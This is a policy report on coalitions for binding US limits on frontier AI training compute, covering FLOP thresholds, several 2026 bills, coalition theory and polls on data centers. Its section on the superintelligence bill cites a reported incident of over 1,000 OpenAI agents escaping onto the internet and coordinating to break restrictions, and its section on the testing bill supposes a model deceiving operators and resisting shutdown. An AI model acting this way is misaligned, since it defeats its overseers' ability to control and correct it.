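# Potential political coalitions for binding limits on frontier AI compute

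## What a binding limit is and what a coalition for one must do

A binding limit on frontier AI compute is a law that bars developers from using or building more than a set amount of the computing power behind the most capable AI models. Congress has passed no such law. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several kinds of limit since 2023, and a few members of Congress have introduced or announced bills. By 2026, many other Americans had grievances against the AI industry over data centers, power bills and jobs. Whether these people could pass a limit together depends partly on which limit they want and partly on how many votes an American law needs.

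### Compute and how people count it

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models. To train a model, engineers feed it a very large amount of data while software adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. This work is arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts.

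A training run is measured in total FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the link with Nvidia's A100, which performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. American proposals often use a total of 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching it would take roughly 530,000 A100s running at full speed for a week, or 41,000 for three months. Real clusters run below full speed, so they would need more chips or more time.

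Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI models and chips, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 24 times its estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. These estimates are uncertain. When a company discloses too little, Epoch infers a model's compute from its test scores, and when it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Some newer models have no public FLOP figure. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips in Texas to train GPT-6 Astra, its largest training run yet. Calculating the FLOP total would also require knowing the type of chip and how long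 the chips ran.

A legal limit could hardly rely on outsiders' guesses, so developers, or the cloud firms that rent them chips, would have to hand over records. Heim and Koessler say one advantage of compute is that a cloud firm can verify a developer's usage without revealing the developer's secrets.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why legislators target compute rather than data or algorithms, the other two technical inputs to AI. Chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, while anyone can copy an algorithm. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. Regulators can measure how much computation a run uses, and a handful of companies dominate the design and manufacture of the chips. The paper lists physical caps on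 compute and changes to the overall pace of AI progress among the things governments could do with this leverage, though its authors disagree about which would be wise.

Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic also train leading models, but they rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic 1.2 million, both with wide margins of error. A limit on training would affect companies that rent compute, while a halt to construction would first affect the companies that own it.

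### The forms a limit can take

The simplest binding limit caps the amount of computation, measured in FLOP, that anyone may use for a single training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that four specify a number for this cap. One of the four, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict training. The others, also from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

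| Proposal | Monitoring or licence above (FLOP) | Training forbidden above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² (monitoring) | 10²⁴ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none given | 10²⁵ |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ (licence) | 10²⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ (licence) | 10²⁷ |

The strictest of these ceilings is a thousandth of the loosest. A ceiling of 10²⁴ would rule out training a new model with even a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated compute. A ceiling of 10²⁷ would have allowed every run with a public estimate, though at fivefold growth a year the frontier would go from Grok 4's level to that ceiling, a doubling, in about five months. Two people who both support "a compute limit" may therefore disagree about whether to return to pre-2023 levels or stop just above today's.

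A ceiling at either level does not restrict existing models or most of what developers do with their chips. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Better algorithms also let developers train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

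A compute limit must also define what counts as part of a training run. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage, because later fine-tuning usually adds around 1% to the total and developers repeat it many times. But they cite estimates that these later improvements can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. A recital in the European Union's AI Act instead counts the compute for everything done to enhance a model before release. The case for leaving out the later stages looks weaker now, because reasoning models, which gain much of their ability after pre-training, have become the norm since Heim and Koessler wrote.

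A cap on yearly growth is gentler at the start. Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, proposed that humanity hold the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from 2020 to 2050, by analogy with the 2°C target of the Paris climate agreement. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the largest run could grow about 1.6 times a year. A decade of that multiplies it by a hundred, where a decade of the recent trend would multiply it by nearly ten million. What the cap leaves untouched is everything under the moving line, so companies behind the leader can still catch up, and the line itself never stops rising. Legislators would also have to choose a starting point, and that is the argument over the ceiling again. (Nardo's began before the growth that produced GPT-4.)

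A construction moratorium can be enforced without counting FLOPs, because inspectors only have to notice a building site. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 would halt new data centers until Congress passes wider AI legislation, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Existing chips could keep running, and owners could replace them with faster ones unless the text also covered upgrades. Developers could also build abroad, as OpenAI is doing in the United Arab Emirates. The halt would affect companies that train nothing, since Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together probably used under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its effect would depend on how long it lasted. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5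 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so even a short halt would leave a good deal of new hardware with no American data center to house it.

Under a permit system, nobody may train a model above a compute threshold without a regulator's approval. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar outlined in September 2026, would lead toward a similar system by pausing advanced development until a new agency has rules and a review process. The most important thing a permit statute leaves open is how often the regulator will refuse. The result could be anything from no limit, if the agency approves every training run, to a ban, if it approves none. Supporters who expect the regulator to act differently can therefore vote for the same permit system and find out later that they disagreed.

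Some proposals restrict how companies use compute but not how much they have. In August 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggested that frontier companies spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which leaves about 5% for making models more capable. Raising the customers' share to 100% would turn the rule into a pause. The project also floated a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. Companies could still buy as many chips as they liked, stockpile training data during a pause, and keep making existing models cheaper to run. Enforcement would need auditors with deep access inside each company.

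### Thresholds that cover and thresholds that forbid

Most compute thresholds in law so far impose duties on developers without limiting how much compute they may use. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and its developer must then test the model, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. Two bills took the same approach. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined the models it covered partly by compute, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024). A 2025 Senate bill would require developers who start a training run above 10²⁶ operations to join a federal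 evaluation programme, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds should serve as an initial filter. They call compute a crude proxy for risk, good enough to pick out models that deserve a closer look but too crude to settle alone what a developer must do, though they would allow precautionary measures that regulators can lift later. This is largely because a filter that wrongly catches a harmless model burdens its developer with some testing and paperwork, whereas a prohibition would block the model. Supporters of a hard ceiling answer that letting a dangerous model through could be irreversible, and that testing it after training may come too late.

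This distinction matters when reading the political record, because a legislator who votes for a covering threshold has agreed to monitor the largest developers but may be unwilling to stop them.

Fixed thresholds of either kind also catch more companies each year. The first model above 10²⁶ was Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A law that only a few firms oppose at first could soon be opposed by dozens. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published an argument for regulating developers based on features of the company instead, such as its yearly spending on AI research or compute. That would spare small developers for longer, but it only changes who the rules cover, and someone would still have to decide what they forbid.

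### From bill to law

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill. It then goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote, and most bills get no further. In the House, 218 members can pull a bill out of committee by signing a discharge petition, but they rarely do. The full House passes bills by simple majority, which is 218 if all 435 members vote.

The Senate is harder because ending debate on a bill takes 60 of 100 senators, although the final vote needs only a majority. Budget bills are exempt from the 60-vote rule, but only for provisions that are chiefly about money. A tax on compute might qualify, but a ban on training almost certainly would not. Supporters can avoid a separate floor fight by attaching a limit to a bill that Congress feels it must pass, such as the annual defense authorisation, but they still need 60 votes.

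Both chambers must pass the same bill in identical form. The president then signs or vetoes it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators at full attendance. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but a Republican president can veto bills until January 2029. Bills that have not become law lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A treaty, such as the one Andrea Miotti helped draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present but no House vote.

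### Coalitions that enact and coalitions that block

William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that when players compete for a fixed prize and know where everyone stands, they build a coalition just large enough to win, because each extra partner takes a share of the prize. By this logic, a sponsor with 60 certain senators has no reason to raise the compute limit to please a 61st. In practice sponsors are never certain, so they recruit extra supporters. Because a law has to pass the House, get 60 votes in the Senate and be approved by the president, the smallest winning coalition for a compute limit is much bigger than half of Congress.

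Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described a different kind of partnership in the magazine *Regulation* in 1983. Baptists want liquor stores shut on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers want the same because it increases their sales, so the two groups don't have to like each other to support the same rule. In a campaign for a construction moratorium, people who fear human extinction could supply the moral argument, while households that would otherwise pay for new power lines have money at stake.

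Legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreements" for cases where people agree on an outcome without agreeing on the reasons for it (*Harvard Law Review*, 1995). The crowd that opposed a data center in Howell Township, Michigan, in September 2025 is a small example. Almost two-thirds of the speakers raised water and others spoke about losing a rural way of life, but they all wanted the planning commission to refuse. Such agreement is easier on a yes-or-no question than on a number. Michaël Trazzi, who organised an AI safety protest in San Francisco in March 2026, left the details of a pause vague. Understanding AI reported that about 200 people came, compared with about 25 at earlier protests of the kind. But a bill has to specify the details, including whether the compute threshold is 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations.

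Blocking a compute limit takes much less agreement than enacting one. George Tsebelis showed in *Veto Players* (2002) that change becomes harder as more actors can refuse it and as their preferences move apart. In the Senate, 41 members can stop a limit even if their reasons are unrelated, while an enacting coalition has to stay united behind one text through every stage.

The side that prefers what happens if nobody acts has the advantage, because it only has to block. When Congress does nothing, training continues, so in Washington the advantage goes to the AI industry. A data center often needs a zoning change or a permit and can't be built without one, so a few hundred residents can stop it without agreeing on anything else. Such wins are local, so a developer can try elsewhere. After one withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar one a hundred miles north.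 The industry loses its advantage in Congress when it asks for preemption, a federal law that overrides state AI laws, because it then needs the votes of 60 senators.

### The groups

AI safety advocates fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control, and many of them want a limit on training for its own sake. Residents who oppose data centers are fighting particular projects, mostly over water, electricity rates and the character of their communities. Environmental groups object to the power and water that the whole build-out consumes. Unions divide by trade. Actors, writers and drivers want protection from AI that could replace them, while construction unions have members who earn their living building data centers. The populist right includes Republican politicians, activists and commentators who distrust large technology companies and have split with their party's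 pro-industry wing. National-security hawks judge AI policy mainly by its effect on the contest with China, so they may support keeping chips out of Chinese hands but oppose any ceiling that binds only Americans.

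## What the federal bills would limit

Members of Congress have already written several of these groups' demands into bills. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, sponsors two of them. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214, with H.R. 9442 in the House) would halt data center construction. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), which he introduced with Representative Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, would pause the training of large models and permanently outlaw some kinds of AI. An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, S. 2938, also has a compute threshold, but only to decide whose models the government tests. The Senate sent all three bills to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, so that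 committee's chair can keep them all from a vote.

### A halt to building

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) counts a site as an AI data center if it meets either a use test or a hardware test. The use test covers any site where a company develops or runs AI models "at scale", but the bill does not define that phrase or set a minimum size for it. The hardware test covers sites above 20 megawatts that either deliver 20 kilowatts or more to a single server rack or cool their components with liquid. A site that meets the hardware test counts regardless of what it computes, so the moratorium would also cover a large liquid-cooled supercomputer used for weather forecasting. Adjoining sites under common control count as one, which prevents a company from avoiding the hardware test by splitting a campus into 19-megawatt halls.

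A site below 20 megawatts that trains AI models at scale is therefore still an AI data center under the bill, although a court or an agency would have to decide what "at scale" means.

Construction and upgrading could not "commence or proceed" after the bill became law, so builders would have to stop work on half-finished projects. The ban on upgrading applies to existing sites as well as new ones. *Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, describes a halt on building or upgrading "all new AI data center projects", which could wrongly suggest that owners of running sites may upgrade freely. The Senate text doesn't define upgrading, but it counts equipment and server racks as part of the data center, so replacing old chips with faster ones would probably be an upgrade.

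The halt would last until Congress enacted one or more laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it. Those laws would have to prevent job displacement, share the companies' wealth with the public, and ensure that the government reviews and approves AI products before release. Data centers built afterwards could not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change, harm the environment or receive government subsidies. They would also have to create union jobs, and affected communities could reject them.

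One Congress can't bind the next, so a later law could end the halt even if none of the conditions had been met. The conditions are better read as what the sponsors want in return for lifting it. The bill would matter mainly because it would reverse who benefits when Congress does nothing. Once the halt was law, it would stay in place unless Congress acted, and the industry would need 60 senators to lift it. Anyone who cared about just one of the conditions could then hold out for it.

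The bill would also require the Commerce Secretary, from the day of enactment, to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for AI training and deployment at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those that would lift the American halt. It is hard to think of a country with such laws, since they would include a bar on data center subsidies and a requirement for union jobs. The export ban would therefore cut off Britain and Japan along with China. It would also keep American developers from avoiding the halt by building abroad, as OpenAI could otherwise do at its site in the United Arab Emirates.

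Enforcement is light by comparison. The Energy Secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance, but the Senate text contains no fines or prison terms.

### A pause on training

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would restrict AI models rather than data centers. The House version generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. That is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and a fiftieth of its estimate for Grok 4, so the bill's pause would cover new models on the scale of GPT-4, which was released in early 2023.

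During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released. Companies could keep selling models already on the market. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar told reporters, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. But the models behind ChatGPT would have to stay as they are, because even a little extra training counts as a modification.

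Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length would therefore depend heavily on the president. A president who wanted development to resume could hire quickly and issue minimal rules, while one who neglected the department could leave the pause running for years, perhaps unintentionally.

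The new secretary would also adjust the 10²⁵ threshold every year. Lowering it would compensate for better algorithms, while raising it by a fixed factor during a pause would work like the growth cap that Nardo proposed. Neither the construction bill nor S. 2938 limits how fast compute may grow, and this yearly adjustment is the closest any of the three bills comes to doing so.

After the pause ended, the threshold above which training had been forbidden would determine which companies need a federal charter. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that firms would submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before public release. Regulators would have full access to their systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News. The Trump administration rejects this approach, and its Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory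 licensing of models before release, as The Standard notes.

The permanent ban has no compute figure. It covers AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, and AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The earlier outline, which Sanders and Casar published in early September, would have covered a system that merely matched human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. Under the later wording, the ban would cover a system that matched but did not exceed human performance only if it could also destroy or disempower humanity.

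Accounts of the bill differ on a related clause about what the sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify one's own functions. Roll Call reports a ban on systems that display them. Stan, working from the section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for. The difference matters because chatbots already write convincing falsehoods on request, so a literal ban on any system able to deceive could cover products now on sale.

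A ban on capabilities is also harder to apply in advance than a ban on compute. A developer can calculate before a training run whether it will pass 10²⁵ operations, but nobody can be sure what the finished model will be able to do. That is a good reason to put a compute pause before the permanent ban, and it explains why a bill about superintelligence includes a compute threshold, even though compute doesn't directly measure superintelligence.

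The penalties are the harshest of the three bills. Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly violate the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Others could be banned from the AI industry for 10 years. Companies could lose their charters and have to surrender their technology for destruction. The department could also order a dangerous system off the internet. Sanders compares these penalties to the laws on unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

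In September, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders defended the bill's severity in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It cited the July incident in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. It also quoted earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause development if their models outpaced their safeguards. On this view, the bill would hold the companies to those promises.

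### A duty to join a testing programme

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, sets a compute threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. A developer could exceed it but would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over its code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day and could not release the model.

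However, the tests have no pass mark. The ban on release depends only on whether the developer takes part, so a company that cooperated fully could release a model even if the government's testers found that it deceived its operators and resisted being shut down.

The programme would collect data on the likelihood of loss of control, weaponisation by a foreign adversary, attacks on critical infrastructure and damage to labour markets. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, with recommendations on licensing and on monitoring AI hardware and cloud computing. The programme would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". It would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

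Hawley and Blumenthal define superintelligence more narrowly than Sanders and Casar. Their definition requires a system to be able to operate autonomously for long stretches, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, either superhuman performance or the ability to overpower humanity is enough. The Hawley-Blumenthal definition also has much less effect, because it only guides what the department studies.

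They also keep Congress in control of the threshold. The Energy Secretary may propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it takes effect only if a joint resolution approving it becomes law. The threshold would probably stay at 10²⁶ as more models exceeded it. It is also unclear from the text whether compute from later stages of training counts towards the total, a point on which Heim and Koessler differ from the EU's AI Act.

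At least one other Republican, Sen. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, has adopted the testing idea. Her wider proposal includes a Department of Energy evaluation programme with the same name. As Scripps News describes them, two other bipartisan bills from 2026 also regulate developers without capping compute. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk.

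### The same chips under each bill

These limits are far apart. The following example uses round figures and this report's own arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, roughly 40% of its peak speed. It draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. A cluster of 10,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, draws 14 megawatts and reaches 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. A site of 950 megawatts would hold about 680,000 chips and reach the same total in about ten hours.

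| Training run | 10,000 chips (14 MW) | 680,000 chips (950 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days | 10 hours |
| 10²⁶ operations | 9.5 months | 4 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 6 weeks |

If the large site is already running when the construction bill becomes law, the bill would let it train a 10²⁵ model every day. In six weeks it could reach 10²⁷, the loosest ceiling in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. The bill would block construction of the small cluster, which is under the 20-megawatt test but would probably count as a site for developing AI at scale. The bill could therefore forbid a new cluster that needs two months for a GPT-4-sized run while allowing an existing one that needs less than a day.

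The superintelligence bill does the reverse. During its pause, neither site could train a model of 10²⁵ operations, however long the training took. But a company could immediately start building another 950-megawatt site and fill it with chips that serve existing models to customers, so the bill would not help neighbours worried about the power lines. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, both sites could train any model, but their owners would have to cooperate with the government once a model passed 10²⁶ operations.

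These figures slightly overstate what the large site can do, since engineers struggle to keep hundreds of thousands of chips working efficiently on one run. Newer chips have the opposite effect because they do more work per watt. Neither effect changes the comparison much.

A construction halt would still restrain training eventually. In three months, a 950-megawatt site full of H100s could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations, four times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If frontier training compute grew fivefold a year, it would reach that level in less than a year. Developers could delay the constraint by running longer, linking several sites or devoting more of their existing chips to training. The halt would therefore limit training later and more gradually than a training ceiling, which would limit it from the first day.

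### Whose demands the clauses answer

| Demand | Construction bill | Superintelligence bill | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower power bills | Later data centers must not raise them | None | None |
| Water | Quarterly reports on use | None | None |
| Union labour | Prevailing wages, apprenticeships, project labour agreements | None | None |
| Jobs threatened by AI | Laws to prevent displacement and share wealth | None | Data on harm to labour markets |
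| Existential risk | Federal approval before release | Training pause, permanent ban, prison | Tests for loss of control |
| Chips abroad | No exports to countries without similar laws | Export controls, international agreements | None |

The construction bill offers something to the widest range of groups. Its single list of conditions covers households, unions, environmental groups and people who fear extinction, though some of its protections are stronger than others. Water was the most common complaint at the Howell Township hearing, but the bill only requires the Energy Department to cover it in quarterly reports, unless a future law treated heavy water use as harm to the environment. Consumers get firmer protection, since a later data center must not increase their bills at all.

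Unions get a similarly mixed deal. After the halt, new data centers would have to pay prevailing wages, the going rate for a trade in an area, and use project labour agreements, which set pay and conditions for a whole site before work begins. That is a good offer to the building trades, but their members could not build or upgrade AI data centers during the halt, whose length is unknown. For workers who fear replacement by AI, the bill includes a condition on preventing job displacement but leaves a later Congress to work out how to do it.

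Existential risk appears mainly in the construction bill's findings, which have no legal force of their own. They include AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. The operative clause requires the government to review AI products before release for threats to workers' health, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity". Safety advocates could reasonably see that as a promise of a later law, and some dispute whether a construction halt serves their cause.

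The superintelligence bill, by contrast, has no provision on electricity rates, water or union labour. The sponsors' release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, is about catastrophe and control throughout. The bill is therefore much more focused on safety advocates' concerns, and it avoids a fight with the building trades, but it gives residents near a data center no particular reason to call their senator. None of the three bills combines a training limit with protections for ratepayers.

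### What the texts can show

A bill's text is good evidence of the bargain its sponsors are offering, since they chose what to include, but poor evidence that anyone has accepted it. The union clauses in the construction bill show that Sanders wanted union support, but not that any union agreed to the halt. Even a group that shares the sponsors' main concern may not support their bill. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

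Sponsors who expect a bill to fail can also promise more. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times, described the superintelligence bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and as an indication of how progressives are approaching AI before the 2028 presidential race. The bill did receive some unexpected support from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who endorsed it as individuals.

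The Democratic victories in November change who will consider these bills. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House version, has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence to top the Democratic agenda on "day 1", according to The Standard. When sponsors reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, they can rewrite any clause, including the 10²⁵ threshold.

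## What opinion polls show

Pollsters asked Americans about data centers many times in 2026, but rarely, if ever, about a ceiling on training compute. Most people don't want a new data center near their home, and most think AI is developing too fast. Support for particular remedies is much less steady. A majority supports a national halt to data center construction when pollsters offer it alone, but only about a quarter of voters choose it over a milder alternative.

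### Data centers nearby

The clearest evidence of change comes from *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), in which the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center compares answers to the same question in two surveys. In February and March, 49% of respondents somewhat or strongly opposed building new data centers in their area. In the second survey, which SSRS conducted among 1,320 adult citizens between June 16 and July 19, 61% were opposed, 14% were in favour and 25% took neither side. Opposition was 69% among Democrats, 54% among Republicans and 53% among independents.

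Views of AI hardly changed between spring and summer. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, a difference that could be chance. In both seasons, about two-thirds thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. A new wave of worry about AI is therefore unlikely to have caused the 12-point jump in opposition to local data centers. Frequent AI users are also much less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country (29% against 54%), but almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60% against 64%).

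Pew Research Center measured a similar shift with larger samples. It surveyed 8,512 adults in late January, and 39% thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, 38% mostly bad for home energy costs and 30% mostly bad for the quality of life nearby (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026, *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas*). When Pew asked again between July 20 and August 9, this time with 10,548 adults, those figures had risen to 54%, 50% and 49% (Kennedy, 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*). In January, 25% thought data centers were good for local jobs and 15% thought they were bad, but by August the two sides were about even.

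Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) reports that 60% of respondents in the August survey expressed little or no comfort with a new data center nearby, including 68% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The ideological gap among Democrats was wider than the gap between the parties, with 81% of liberal Democrats uncomfortable compared with 58% of moderate and conservative ones. Ideology made almost no difference among Republicans.

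Other polls found that between 34% and 72% of respondents opposed a data center nearby. The highest figure came from an Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Gallup found nearly as much opposition in March, according to Jones (2026), *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, and Fortune (2026) gives the exact split. A CNBC poll by Hart Research Associates and Public Opinion Strategies found that 63% of US voters opposed a site within ten miles of home, according to UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*.

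The lowest figure comes from Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI labs. In its poll of 6,872 registered voters (Particle.news, *Half of Voters Support a Temporary Moratorium on New Data‑Center Construction*), 38% said they would support a data center near their home and 34% would oppose one (Axios, 2026).

| Pollster | Reported by | Dates in 2026 and sample | Result for a nearby data center |
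|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Fortune | March, adults | 71% oppose, 27% favour |
| Milltown Partners | Axios | May 10–20, 6,872 registered voters | 34% oppose, 38% support |
| SSRS | Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19, 1,320 adult citizens | 61% oppose, 14% support |
| Pew | Pew Research Center | July 20–August 9, 10,548 adults | 60% uncomfortable, 26% at least somewhat comfortable |
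| Ipsos | The Pulse of NH | October 9–13, 2,545 adults | 72% oppose (Democrats 81%, Republicans 58%) |
| Hart and Public Opinion Strategies | UA.News | October 14–18, about half of 1,000 registered voters | 63% oppose, 13% support (Democrats 80% opposed) |

Part of the spread comes from differences in the answer options. Gallup's two sides add up to 98%, so almost everyone picked a side, while a quarter of SSRS's respondents chose a neutral answer. That difference can't explain why only Milltown found more supporters than opponents. Milltown's clients would welcome that result, but the firm also published the unwelcome finding that 49% of the same voters support a temporary ban on construction.

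Most opponents of data centers do not have a particular site in mind. Only 8% of the opponents in Milltown's poll knew of a data center near their home, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Pew calculates that 42% of adults live within five miles of an existing or planned one, so many people probably live near a data center without knowing it. Pew also found similar views among people who live near one and people who do not. In the Ipsos poll, 66% opposed new data centers anywhere in the country, and 72% opposed one in their own community. That gap should be much larger if people mainly wanted the buildings somewhere else.

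### A national halt to construction

Heatmap, a news site that covers climate and energy, commissioned the poll most favourable to the idea behind the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. Embold Research surveyed 4,118 registered voters by text message between May 15 and 28, and a majority supported a nationwide halt to new data centers. Democrats backed it by 66% to 19%, independents by 58% to 21% and Republicans by 55% to 28%. Rural voters were almost ten points more likely than urban and suburban voters to support a moratorium.

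A Milltown poll from the same month found 49% in favour of a moratorium, 16% against and 27% neutral. Only 34% of its respondents opposed a data center near home, so at least 15% supported a moratorium without opposing a local project. A June YouGov poll for *The Economist* also found more support for stopping construction than for any other answer, though not a majority (Draeger, 2026, *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*).

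Support for a halt to new data center construction fell sharply in July, when Morning Consult gave 2,202 registered voters a choice of remedies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, commissioned the poll. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) reports that 57% preferred "Clear rules: transparency, community input, and protections against higher bills", and 23% preferred a moratorium "halting the construction of all new data centers". The rest chose neither or weren't sure.

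Heatmap's poll and ARI's differ by more than 30 points, though they were taken less than two months apart. Timing can't explain the gap, because opposition to data centers was rising over that period. Embold asked Heatmap's respondents only whether they supported a halt, while Morning Consult asked ARI's to choose between a halt and an alternative. The wording also favored ARI's preferred answer, listing three attractive features for it and none for the moratorium. ARI was promoting a "Data Center Bill of Rights" at the time, which 73% of respondents also supported.

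ARI reports that 71% of voters want stronger rules or limits on data center construction. That figure combines the 42% who thought data centers were beneficial but needed disclosure rules with the 29% who thought their costs outweighed their benefits. These two groups might well vote on opposite sides of a moratorium.

Other organisations had already found a preference for milder remedies. In March, Becker and Sagatelova (2026) argued in *Do Americans Believe Banning Data Centers Will Lower Electricity Prices?*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, that a nationwide moratorium had little support outside Washington. According to Moneywise, Navigator Research found in 2025 that protecting consumers from the costs of data centers appealed to people more than halting construction. Heatmap's numbers suggest that Third Way's claim was wrong by May, at least for a plain yes-or-no question.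 But a senator who wants to block a halt could instead introduce and vote for a ratepayer protection bill, and ARI's result suggests that most voters would be content with that.

### The pace of AI and proposals to pause it

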